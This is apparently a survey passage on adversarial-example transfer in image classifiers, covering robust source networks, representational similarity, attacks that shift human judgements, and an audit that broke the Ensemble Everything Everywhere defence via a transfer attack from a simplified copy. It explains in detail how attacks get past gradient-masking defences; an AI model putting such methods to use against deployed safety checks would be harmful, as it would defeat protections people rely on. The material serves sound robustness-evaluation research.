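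The design makes this outcome likely. At one of the tested settings, the attack had an ℓ2 budget of roughly 1.3, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2, so the attack could overwhelm any of them. Ignoring weak features also adds little error when the task is to reconstruct the input. Because this task has no labels, the weak features aren't "useful" in the 2019 sense of predicting a class. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy features only approximate that definition and that the idea needs testing on real networks.

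### Predictions for a defended classifier

If transfer comes from non-robust features, adversarial examples from undefended networks should add few errors to a classifier that really resists most ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, because they reverse patterns that the classifier no longer relies on. As expected, such examples added only 1.3 percentage points of error to the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Examples from another defended network should transfer better, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) report. Transfer should also return at larger perturbation budgets. Crawford and colleagues found that reversing a defended network's features took an average ℓ∞ perturbation of about 13/255, compared with about 3/255 for an undefended one.

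Nakkiran's account predicts that adversarial examples that exploit a defect of one network will rarely transfer, however many such defects the classifier has. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, more than a third of the successful examples at 8/255 barely affected copies trained in the same way. An evaluator who generated examples only on those copies would probably miss most of these weaknesses, and only an attack on the classifier itself would reveal them.

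Li and colleagues' results imply that the source network's training method matters more for transfer than its architecture. A classifier trained with labels may withstand adversarial examples made on a contrastive network only because the two networks learned differently, so we would learn little about the defence from such a test.

Superposition leads to a less definite prediction. In the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, adversarial training reduced the overlap between features but left their arrangement very similar. If the same is true of image classifiers, examples from undefended networks would still push inputs in a harmful direction and would start to succeed as the budget grew. If adversarial training instead rearranges the features, transfer could stay low even at budgets where white-box attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues leave this question to future work.

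On any of these accounts, a transfer attack that does more damage than the white-box attack is still a warning sign. If the white-box attack succeeds and transfer fails, the relabelling experiment could help tell the accounts apart. An evaluator would run it on the defended classifier's adversarial examples, using a larger budget than the 2019 control did so that the attack usually works, and check whether a new network learns the true classes from them.

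## Transfer from adversarially trained networks to other networks and to people

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool and changes the attacks someone can compute on it. If defended networks no longer use non-robust features and rely on much the same robust ones, an attack on one should work on the others. It might also work on people, if they use some of those features too. Experiments have found transfer both to other networks and to people, and these results help to show where a defended classifier's decision boundary lies.

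### Slightly robust sources

Targeted attacks rarely transfer between undefended networks, so they are a demanding test of what two networks have in common. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, 2021) computed such attacks on ResNet-50s, most adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of up to 5. They took 1,000 images, one from each class, and assigned each a different wrong class. After 300 attack steps, they gave the altered images to other networks and counted a success only when a network chose the assigned class. The attack used momentum, random image distortions and blurred gradients, which help keep it from overfitting to the source network.

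The table gives success rates for an ℓ∞ attack budget of 16/255. The columns differ only in the ℓ2 budget used to train the source.

| Target | Undefended source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
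| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

An ℓ2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a standard ImageNet input, changes each pixel value by about a fifteenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Training the source network against perturbations this small still raised the attack success rate on the vision transformer from 3.9% to 33.4%. The convolutional targets were most vulnerable to adversarial examples from the source trained at 0.1, while the two transformer-based targets were more vulnerable to those from the source trained at 1. Adversarial examples from even more robust sources were less successful against undefended targets.

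Springer and colleagues attacked five networks adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Adversarial examples from an undefended source did not transfer to these networks, even though the perturbations were larger than those the networks had been trained to resist. The success rate rose substantially as the source became more robust.

Springer and colleagues also compared activations inside the networks. They altered one photograph, again within 16/255, until the source's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to a second photograph. They then gave the altered photograph and the second one to another network and measured the cosine between its two sets of activations, averaged over 9,900 pairs. On the vision transformer, the cosine was 0.066 when the source was undefended, 0.206 when it had trained at 0.25 to 0.5, and 0.086 when it had trained at 5. On Xception, a convolutional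 network, the corresponding figures were 0.462, about 0.58 and 0.404. The rise and fall across the three kinds of source is more informative than the absolute values, which mean little because an undefended source gave a cosine of 0.529 on CLIP, where its targeted attacks almost never worked.

Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network shares features with every undefended network they tested, whereas undefended networks share surprisingly few features with one another. They suggest that a very robust network ignores many of the non-robust features that undefended networks rely on, so an attack on it doesn't alter those features and transfers less well to undefended networks.

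### Robust sources against robust targets

*Defense That Attacks* tested untargeted transfer on a larger scale. It assembled 36 architectures, each in an undefended and an adversarially trained version. From these, it used both versions of four small architectures as sources and both versions of eight large ones as targets. The attack ran on 2,000 ImageNet images at an ℓ∞ budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

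| Source | Undefended targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Undefended | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

*Defense That Attacks* stresses the 13.2% and argues that widespread adversarial training could produce a population of networks whose adversarial examples transfer especially well to one another. The first row weakens this reading. Adversarially trained targets start from a lower accuracy, and attacks from robust sources lower the accuracy of both kinds of target by almost the same amount, about 51 to 52 percentage points. The defended targets lose a larger share of their original accuracy (80% against 66%), so they are somewhat more vulnerable, but the difference is much smaller than a comparison of 13.2% with 26.6% suggests.

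The difference within the right-hand column is much better supported. Attacks from undefended sources lowered the defended targets' accuracy by 16 points, while attacks from defended sources lowered it by 51. The defended source lowered accuracy more in all 32 pairings with a defended target. Someone who tests a defended classifier only with attacks from undefended networks could therefore miss most of the errors that transfer attacks can cause.

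The large attack budget limits what we can conclude about the defences. The networks were trained with a budget of 2, but the transfer attacks used 16. White-box PGD at a budget of 5 already reduced the accuracy of all 36 adversarially trained networks to between 3% and 13%. The transfer attacks succeeded far above the budget at which anyone would expect these networks to resist attack, and they don't show how well adversarial examples made on them would transfer at a budget of 2.

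Even after adversarial training, attacks transferred better within an architecture family than across families. When source and target were both defended, attacks between convolutional networks reduced accuracy to 9.0% on average, and the attack from one vision transformer to another reduced it to 6.9%. Across the two families, accuracy was 19% when the source was convolutional and 24% when it was a transformer. Defended networks may share features, and may share more of them with networks of the same family.

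To explain the pattern, *Defense That Attacks* uses integrated gradients to compare what the two kinds of network respond to. This method adds up a network's gradient as an image brightens from black to the full photograph, to give each pixel a share of the credit for the output. On a picture of an ostrich, most of the credit went to the head, body and legs for an adversarially trained DenseNet121, and to feather texture and patches of background for the undefended version. On this account, an attack on the defended network damages the parts of the picture that any good classifier needs. The idea is plausible, but the paper shows only a few example images and doesn't measure how often the difference appears or whether it predicts transfer.

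### Do robust networks resemble one another?

Comparing networks on ordinary photographs can make them look more alike than they are. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of one network that recognises cats by their ears and another that uses their tails. Nearly every photograph of a cat shows both, so the two networks respond similarly even though they use different features.

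Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, separated the features by image inversion, a technique that Ilyas and colleagues had used to build datasets. Gradient descent alters a seed image $s$, such as a toucan, until the network's last hidden layer, $f$, responds to it almost as it does to an image $t$ from another class, such as a cat:

$$\min_s \; \frac{\|f(s) - f(t)\|_2}{\|f(t)\|_2}$$

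If the network uses only tails to recognise cats, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, and a second network that looks for ears will not respond to it as a cat. Springer and colleagues' test of internal activations works in nearly the same way but limits the perturbation to 16/255. Springer and Kenyon worked on both papers, so the results are not fully independent.

To score the similarity of two networks, Jones and colleagues used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

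$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^{\top} R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top} R\|_F \; \|R'^{\top} R'\|_F}$$

Each row of $R$ holds one network's activations for one image, after subtracting each unit's average, and $R'$ holds the other network's activations for the same images. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when activations in one network rise and fall with activations in the other. Among nine undefended architectures, the score averaged 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and was much lower on inverted ones. The similarity between architectures on inverted images rose with robustness. From this, Jones conjectures that different architectures converge on similar features if training forces them to be robust, and calls this a modified universality hypothesis.

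Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently arrived at the same kind of test in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, which compared two ResNets and two VGG networks on CIFAR-10. The ResNets resembled each other after ordinary training, and all the architectures were highly similar after adversarial training. A defended network and an undefended one resembled each other less closely.

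Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, re-tested the conjecture with four similarity measures and three datasets. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness under all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it rose for inverted images but not consistently for ordinary ones. On ordinary photographs, two robust networks gave the same label less often than two undefended networks did.

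Part of that disagreement comes from lower accuracy, because networks that make more mistakes have more ways to differ. But Klabunde and colleagues traced most of it to the final layer, which turns features into labels. When they replaced that layer in robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on the same features, the new versions agreed with each other more than the original networks did, whether robust or undefended, even though the new versions were less accurate. Robust networks can therefore share the features that an attack has to change and still label a difficult photograph differently.

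Transfer itself can serve as a measure of similarity. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, take the $n$ images that networks $A$ and $B$ both classify correctly, attack each network with PGD, and give the results to the other:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \ln\left[100 \times \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x \Big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B) \neq y] + \mathbb{1}[B(x_A) \neq y]\Big)\right]$$

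Here $x_A$ is the example computed on $A$, and each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the network makes an error. A small minimum value keeps the logarithm finite. If every attack transfers, the score is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Across 69 undefended ImageNet networks the average was 2.73, which corresponds to about 15% of attacks transferring. ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights averaged 4.23 (about 69%), and those trained by different methods averaged 3.27 (about 26%).

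Hwang and colleagues also compared five ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways. Their average score was 3.15, or about 23%, no higher than for undefended ResNet-50s trained by different methods. Defended networks have a lower maximum score because direct attacks fool them less often, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the other evidence. Twenty-step PGD fooled Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on only about 48% of the images it had classified correctly, so that network would score only about 3.9 when compared with itself. If the five defended networks are similarly robust, around half of the errors that a direct attack could cause also transferred between them, compared with about a quarter for the undefended ResNet-50s.

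Hwang and colleagues warn that their measure assumes a nearly perfect attack, an assumption that can fail after adversarial training. The two averages also come from different datasets. A fair comparison would divide each transfer result by the target's own white-box error rate, at several perturbation budgets.

### Smoother loss or shared features

A simpler explanation is that adversarial training smooths the source network's loss surface, which makes attacks transfer better to every target. The results for undertrained sources give this some support.

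The best source depends on the target. The source's smoothness alone should not produce this pattern, because it would rank sources in roughly the same order against every target. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, the best source for undefended convolutional targets was trained with a perturbation budget of 0.1, and the best sources for transformers were trained with larger budgets. Defended targets became easier to fool as the source's robustness increased well beyond those levels. In *Defense That Attacks*, replacing undefended sources with defended ones lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by another 6 percentage points and that of defended targets by another 35.

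The smoothness account might explain the larger gain against defended targets, because their boundaries are further away and attacks on them benefit more from gradients that stay reliable over a long distance. It does not explain why very robust sources become worse against undefended targets. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* attributed that decline to poorer alignment between the source's and the target's gradients, which depends on both networks.

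The advantage of adversarially trained sources reversed when the source and target had closely related architectures. Attacks from an undefended DenseNet121 reduced an undefended DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, while attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it only to 12.0%. The same happened from a small EfficientNet to a large one (14.4% with the undefended source, 22.9% with the adversarially trained one) and from a small vision transformer to a larger one (33.9% and 39.5%). The source and target in these pairs shared non-robust features, so training the source to ignore those features weakened its attacks.

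Smoothness probably explains part of the improvement in transfer from very slight adversarial training, and shared features explain why the best source depends on the target. A direct test would compare attacks on defended targets from slightly robust sources and from equally smooth undefended sources, perhaps early checkpoints. If smoothness were enough, both sets of attacks should transfer equally well.

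### People as the target

Any perturbation becomes visible if it is large enough. The interesting question is whether attacks on a defended network change people's judgements at sizes where other perturbations do not. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with four kinds of ResNet-50. One was undefended, and the others had trained on adversarial examples with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. ("ANNs" are artificial neural networks.)

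Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs of animals with ℓ2 budgets of up to 30. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. A perturbation of length 30 changes pixel values by about 20 out of 255 (root mean square). This is ten times the budget used to train the most effective network, but much shorter than the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs.

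In the untargeted version, attacks computed on the network trained at 3 changed about 90% of people's answers at the full budget. Random guessing among nine categories would also miss the original category 89% of the time, so this result alone shows only that the original animal had become unrecognisable. In the targeted version, people chose the attacker's category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing, which shows that they saw something else.

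Several controls rule out the size of the perturbation as the cause:

- **Random noise.** Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 as their limit because people's answers are stable under random perturbations up to that size. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that the study's supplement confirms that random perturbations of length 30 had no effect.
- **An undefended source.** Perturbations from the undefended ResNet-50, at the same budgets, hardly affected people's answers and never steered them towards the chosen category.
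- **Blending.** Moving the photograph towards a real picture of the chosen category left people's answers at the baseline rate. A step of 30 covers less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs.

The undefended network's perturbations and the blending are stricter controls than noise, which barely moves an image towards any decision boundary. The undefended network's perturbations were optimised for the same purpose as the defended network's and differed only in the features they exploited.

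The effect changed little between viewing times of 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so it did not depend on brief viewing. It also depended little on the starting image. Targeted attacks succeeded 51% of the time on animal photographs from other collections and 55% of the time on arbitrary pictures from the internet. Images of pure noise became recognisable as the chosen animal 70% of the time, although the method often failed for some categories. The source network's training budget mattered more. The network trained at a budget of 1 produced weaker effects than the one trained at 3, and the one trained at 10 disrupted people's answers less for a given perturbation size.

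### Where a defended boundary lies

Transfer to people provides evidence about the defended network's boundary that transfer to other networks cannot. Two networks might share a misplaced boundary because they were trained on the same data. When an attack on a network also makes people see a different animal, the network's boundary in that direction is at least roughly where the category really changes.

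Gaziv and colleagues could not compute attacks on people directly, so they showed the same transferred images to people and to a second defended network, trained from a different random start. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the network did to reach the same rate of changed answers.

Suppose an attack on a photograph crosses the network's decision boundary at distance 12 and the boundary of people's judgement at 24. An attack of length 30 crosses both, but one of length 15 crosses only the network's, producing an ordinary adversarial example, which the network gets wrong and people get right. Success at 30 doesn't establish how many such images exist at 15, or at the training budget of 3. White-box attacks at the smaller budgets, with people judging the same images, would directly measure the gap between the network's judgement and people's.

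The experiment also tests only the directions that an attack on the network finds. In other directions, the network's boundary might be too far away instead of too close, so that people see a change of category while the network's label stays the same. An attacker would need to start from human judgements to find such images. Agreement on nine broad animal categories also doesn't imply agreement on ImageNet's many breeds of dog.

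If attacks also change people's judgements, perfect robust accuracy may not be the right goal, because the score counts every departure from the original label as an error. Suppose an attack changes 6 of 100 pictures so much that people also label them differently. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would then have a robust accuracy of 94%, and one that scored 100% would disagree with people on those 6. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) combines a study of how robustness grows with scale and a human evaluation, which found that people also misjudged some of the attacked images. Such images limit the score that any defence should aim for, and the limit depends on the attack budget and the resolution of the pictures.

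### Can training remove these errors?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* connects the results on people to a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both study AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend). They debated whether a system trained on human-labelled examples can learn the intended boundary closely enough to withstand a powerful search for exceptions.

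Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce capable systems whose learned functions still contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but receive labels people never intended. He held that more computing power alone would not remove them, and predicted that nobody would have a competitive form of supervised learning without them by the time people were trying to build general AI with machine learning. Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work given enough of both.

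The essay offers evidence for each view. On Yudkowsky's side, it describes *Adversarial Spheres*, in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to separate points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in many dimensions. The network's boundary was an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i x_i^2 = 1$$

and it separates the spheres perfectly only if every $a_i$ lies between about 0.59 and 1. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million test points, yet most of the $a_i$ were outside that range. A random point on the inner sphere has $x_i^2$ close to $1/n$ for most $i$, so the sum is close to the average of the $a_i$, and individual errors cancel out. An attacker can instead choose the point that lies along a single bad axis. If $a_i$ is 1.2 on that axis, the sum is 1.2 and the network puts the point on the wrong sphere. Near-perfect accuracy on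 random tests is therefore compatible with a boundary that is wrong in most directions.

In the essay, the author treats the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a clue that Christiano may be right. If attacks on a defended network have to change what the picture looks like to people, training has removed many of the meaningless exceptions. Writing from outside the field, the author tentatively suggests that non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry explain most adversarial examples, and that better methods, which may need more resources, could remedy them.

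Many squiggles could remain, given the factor of two between people and networks. The adversarially trained vision transformers in *Defense That Attacks* also give a small test of Christiano's point about capacity. The table shows their ImageNet accuracy without an attack and under twenty-step PGD with a budget of 2, the same budget used in training.

| Vision transformer | Parameters | No attack | PGD |
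|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.7 million | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| Small | 22.1 million | 67.8% | 36.0% |
| Base | 86.6 million | 68.3% | 36.4% |
| Large | 304.3 million | 72.4% | 36.6% |

The first increase in size improved robust accuracy a great deal, but the next two, which together multiplied the number of parameters by almost 14, added less than one percentage point. This shows that a larger network alone is not enough with this training method. It doesn't refute Christiano's prediction, which also required more data, because these networks all trained on the same dataset.

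One reader of the essay objected that adversarial training makes a network rely less on certain features without correcting whatever caused it to use them. Others answered that scale also helps, because a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters relied on shape rather than texture in 87% of cases where the two conflicted, compared with 96% for people. The first reader suspected that deliberate changes to training had caused much of that improvement. Another pointed out that KataGo, a Go program trained mainly by playing against itself, is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so human-labelled data can't be the only source of the problem.

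Another objection was that some categories may have no boundary that a robust classifier could learn. A tiny change to a business plan might turn a profit into a loss, and the set of profitable plans could be so intricate that every plan is close to one with the opposite result. The reply was that a boundary need not be smooth to be learnable, and that if current tools failed on such a problem, this would not show that it is impossible. Image categories are an easier case because most small changes to a photograph of a dog still leave a photograph of a dog.

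The most serious objection is that adversarial training requires a definition of the allowed perturbations and assumes that every image within the budget keeps its original label. Neither condition holds if the task is to judge whether a situation is good for people and a powerful AI system can search through any situation. The trainer would have to ask people to label the strange cases directly, which is slow and expensive. Gaziv and colleagues' result, which the essay counts in Christiano's favour, makes this worse. It shows that a modest perturbation can steer human judgements towards an answer the attacker chooses, and a classifier trained to match those judgements exactly would copy their errors.

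## The audit of the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described a defence that needed no adversarial training. It did well against a standard set of strong attacks, and large perturbations computed on it looked to people like the class the attacker had chosen. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) then found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that most of the apparent robustness was not real. The decisive step in their audit was a transfer attack from a simplified copy of the defended network.

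### Noisy copies and many layers

The defence first resizes each CIFAR image to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges the smaller copies to full size and stacks all four into one input with 12 channels instead of the usual 3. It also adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and makes small random changes to its contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human vision, since the eye makes constant tiny movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution. They took a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on these stacks.

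"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" trains a separate linear classifier on each of the network's internal layers. When the network's final output was attacked, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still gave the right label. Attacks on an early, middle or late layer mainly fooled classifiers at a similar depth. These results measure transfer within a single network, and the defence relies on that transfer being low.

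But each of these attacks tried to fool only one layer. Liu and colleagues had already found that examples made by attacking several separate networks at once transfer much better. So although the single-layer attacks transfer poorly, one perturbation could still fool most of the layers.

### The CrossMax rule

The usual way to combine several predictors is to average their scores for each class. An attacker can exploit this by making one predictor extremely confident in the wrong class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax to prevent that. Let $z_{ic}$ be the score that predictor $i$ gives to class $c$. CrossMax has three steps:

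1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score: $a_{ic} = z_{ic} - \max_{c'} z_{ic'}$.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any predictor gives that class: $b_{ic} = a_{ic} - \max_{i'} a_{i'c}$.
3. For each class, take the median of $b_{ic}$ over the predictors, and choose the class with the highest median.

When the predictions come from layers of differing quality, the third step takes a value near the top, such as the third highest, instead of the median.

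In an invented example, three layers score an image of a cat, and an attack has fooled only the last.

| Layer | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 2 |
| Middle | 4 | 3 |
| Late | 1 | 9 |
| Mean | 3.3 | 4.7 |

The mean gives "dog" because of the single 9. Under CrossMax, step 1 turns the cat scores into 0, 0 and −8 and the dog scores into −3, −1 and 0. Step 2 changes nothing because each class's highest score is already 0. The medians are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the defence still gives the right label.

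### Why the claims looked credible

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack, the suite that most researchers use to compare defences. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks (*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, 2020). Two are versions of PGD that need no hand-tuning and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times. AutoAttack takes the worst of the four results for each image. Its settings are the same for every model, so nobody can weaken it by choosing them badly. A variant for randomised defences uses only the two PGD attacks, adapted for the randomness.

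Under this variant, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best version of the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The best adversarially trained networks on the public leaderboard had 73.71% and 42.67%. Each component of the defence seemed to help. On CIFAR-10, the stacked input alone gave 41.44%, adding the layer predictions raised this to 53.12%, and combining three such networks raised it to 71.88%.

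The pictures were perhaps more persuasive than the numbers. An attack targeting "apple" added an edge through a pear so that it looked like two apples, and one targeting "mountain" made a cloud look like snow on a peak. Gradient descent from a plain grey image produced recognisable objects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. This fits the earlier finding by Gaziv and colleagues that adversarial examples from adversarially trained networks transfer to people.

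However, the attacks on the pear and the cloud could change each pixel by up to 128/255, sixteen times the limit in the robustness tests. Finding meaningful changes at that size doesn't rule out meaningless ones that fool the network at 8/255. *Ensemble everything everywhere* also reports getting recognisable pictures from undefended ImageNet classifiers, by building the perturbation from several resolutions and adding noise and small shifts during the attack. The defended network applies similar operations to its input, so its pictures may come more from those operations than from a better decision boundary.

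Another warning sign was that the headline accuracy of the best CIFAR-100 version, 48.16%, was higher than its accuracy after the first attack in the suite (40.63%) or the second (37.32%). Randomness in the network probably explains the difference. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as what the network scores when it sees the attacked images again, and an image that fools it under one draw of noise may not fool it under the next. If so, many of the attack's successes depended on a particular draw, and a better attack would have found perturbations that work under most draws. At 37.32%, the defence would not have beaten the best adversarially trained network.

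### How CrossMax hides a useful direction

Steps 1 to 3 reduce to a single expression for the score of class $c$:

$$s_c = \operatorname{median}_i\, a_{ic} \;-\; \max_i\, a_{ic}$$

A class therefore scores well when the median predictor supports it almost as strongly as the most favourable one does. The overall strength of the predictors' support can cancel out.

Suppose all three layers still favour "cat", with dog scores 3, 1 and 5 points below their cat scores. The dog values after step 1 are −3, −1 and −5, so the dog's final score is −3 − (−1) = −2. If a small perturbation raises the dog score by 0.5 in every layer, the values become −2.5, −0.5 and −4.5, and the final score is still −2. The attacker has made progress in every layer, but the gradient of the defence's output does not reflect it. The output starts to change only when some layer prefers "dog". If the defence averaged the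 layers' scores instead, the dog's final score would rise by 0.5 immediately.

Real layers don't change together like this, so the gradient usually isn't zero. But each class's score depends on only a few layers at a time, and which ones depends on the image. The random noise then gives the attacker a different gradient at every step.

### Two signs of a weak attack

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues began by plotting the loss around test images and found a jagged surface. This hinders attacks that follow gradients, which need small steps to increase the loss fairly steadily. The team attributed this gradient masking to both the defence's randomness and its rule for combining predictions.

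A jagged surface makes an attack's failure plausible but doesn't prove it. For firmer evidence they used a test from Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, which plants adversarial examples in a network and checks whether the attack can find any. For each image, the standard version works as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its limit.
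2. Pass all of them through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new classifier that separates the inner points from the outer ones, and skip the image if it can't do so perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image.

The original image has the same label as the inner points, and every outer point has the other label, so an adversarial example must exist within the perturbation budget. A good attack should find one nearly every time. Random search with about as many tries as the attack shows how hard the task is.

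The attack from the original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time. In the other 40% it missed adversarial examples that were there by construction, so its failures to find them in the real defence were poor evidence of robustness. Those failures did not show that the defence was weak either, because a bad attack can also fail against a good defence. Zimmermann and colleagues had applied the test to thirteen published defences, and eleven of the original evaluations failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

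### Attacking a simplified copy

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues next replaced CrossMax with a mean, attacked the modified copy, and tested the full defence on the resulting images. The table shows the drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with more steps | 54.0% |
| Transfer from the copy with a mean | 32.6% |
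| Transfer with further improvements | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the complete attack lowered robust accuracy from 48% to 14%.

Transfer removed another 21 points after direct PGD had already used extra steps. As with the ImageNet defence that failed against attacks from undefended models, this proves that the direct attack had missed adversarial examples. The ImageNet examples came from separately trained networks, whereas the source and target here are the same trained network apart from the final rule. They should therefore respond to perturbations in much the same way, and the source has a far smoother loss. The attacker needs complete access to the defence to build the copy, so this is still a white-box attack, and an adaptive one, that uses transfer to get round the masked gradient.

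A perturbation can fool the mean by pushing one layer to an extreme score. CrossMax is meant to resist this, so transfer could have failed. Since the examples worked on the full defence so often, the attack must usually have moved enough layers to change that defence's decision too. The layers were less independent than they had appeared under the single-layer attacks.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had come close to running this test. To check for gradient masking, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with a mean in one CIFAR-100 network and attacked the result. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and was 40.62% when they also removed both subtraction steps. They argued that masking would have caused a more drastic fall. But these figures measure how robust each simplified version is to attacks computed on that version. They didn't test the full version on those adversarial examples,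 so the results can't show whether the attacks on the full version were weak.

The audit used 100 images, so an accuracy of 54% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points and an accuracy of 11% has a standard error of about 3. The drop from 61.8% to 54.0% is therefore modest evidence on its own, although it is stronger if both attacks used the same images. The later drops are much too large to be due to chance.

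### An error in the other direction

The first version of the audit, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy close to zero. That figure was wrong because the audit's code allowed perturbations more than ten times too large, as Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort found the error after trying to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of every perturbation and getting different results.

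The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each of which kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point. But after the first round, that starting point was the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. In Fort's replication, the total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. One image from the audit's code had changed by 83/255, and 20 rounds could reach 160/255. No classifier can resist a budget of 160/255, so near-zero accuracy at that budget can't be used to judge a defence.

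Fort reported the problem in December 2024, and Jie Zhang, the first author, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it within days. The revised audit includes a notice about the bug, a note of thanks to Fort and the corrected results. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues also split the code into two scripts, one that makes the images and one that evaluates them. The evaluation script can compare each finished image with its original however many rounds the attack has run.

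Most published checks are designed to detect attacks that are too weak, and this attack would have passed them easily. It succeeded more often than any other attack and would have found planted examples. An adversarial example proves a weakness only if it lies within the budget, so an audit has to check that as carefully as the attack's strength.

### Fort's reply

Fort accepts that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to correctly limited attacks but maintains that its robustness is "non-trivial". The audited version was a demonstration from a public notebook. Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152.

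The new figure is higher than the audit's 14% but doesn't support the original claim. *Ensemble everything everywhere* reported 46.29% for the closest version, a single network with layer predictions. If the new figure is only a little above 20%, Fort's own attack removed more than half of that. The new figure is also an upper limit, since Fort, who designed the defence, may not have found the strongest attack.

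Fort's second argument is that some successful attacks shouldn't count as errors. In a November 2024 lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mostly called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the network had. Fort concludes that perturbations of 8/255 can change what people see, and that a fair measure of robustness should allow for this.

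The general point is reasonable, and the results on attacks that transfer to people support it for larger perturbations, but two selected pictures can't show how often it happens at 8/255. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels across, and a short list of answers makes chance agreement more likely. Fort does not report how the audience labelled the unaltered pictures. The original network classified 65.7% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly, so at 20% robust accuracy an attack fools it on about 46 in every 100 images. People would have to make the same mistake on about 26 of those 46 to bring the score back to the original claim.

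### A healthy pattern

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, also trained a robust classifier without adversarial examples, and its results follow the expected order. Apart from a constant that adjusts for pixel scaling, they minimised

$$\lambda_1\, L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda_2\, \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

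on unaltered images. Leaving aside its weight λ₂, the second term is the amount by which FGSM would raise the loss if the loss were exactly linear, so the penalty stands in for the attack.

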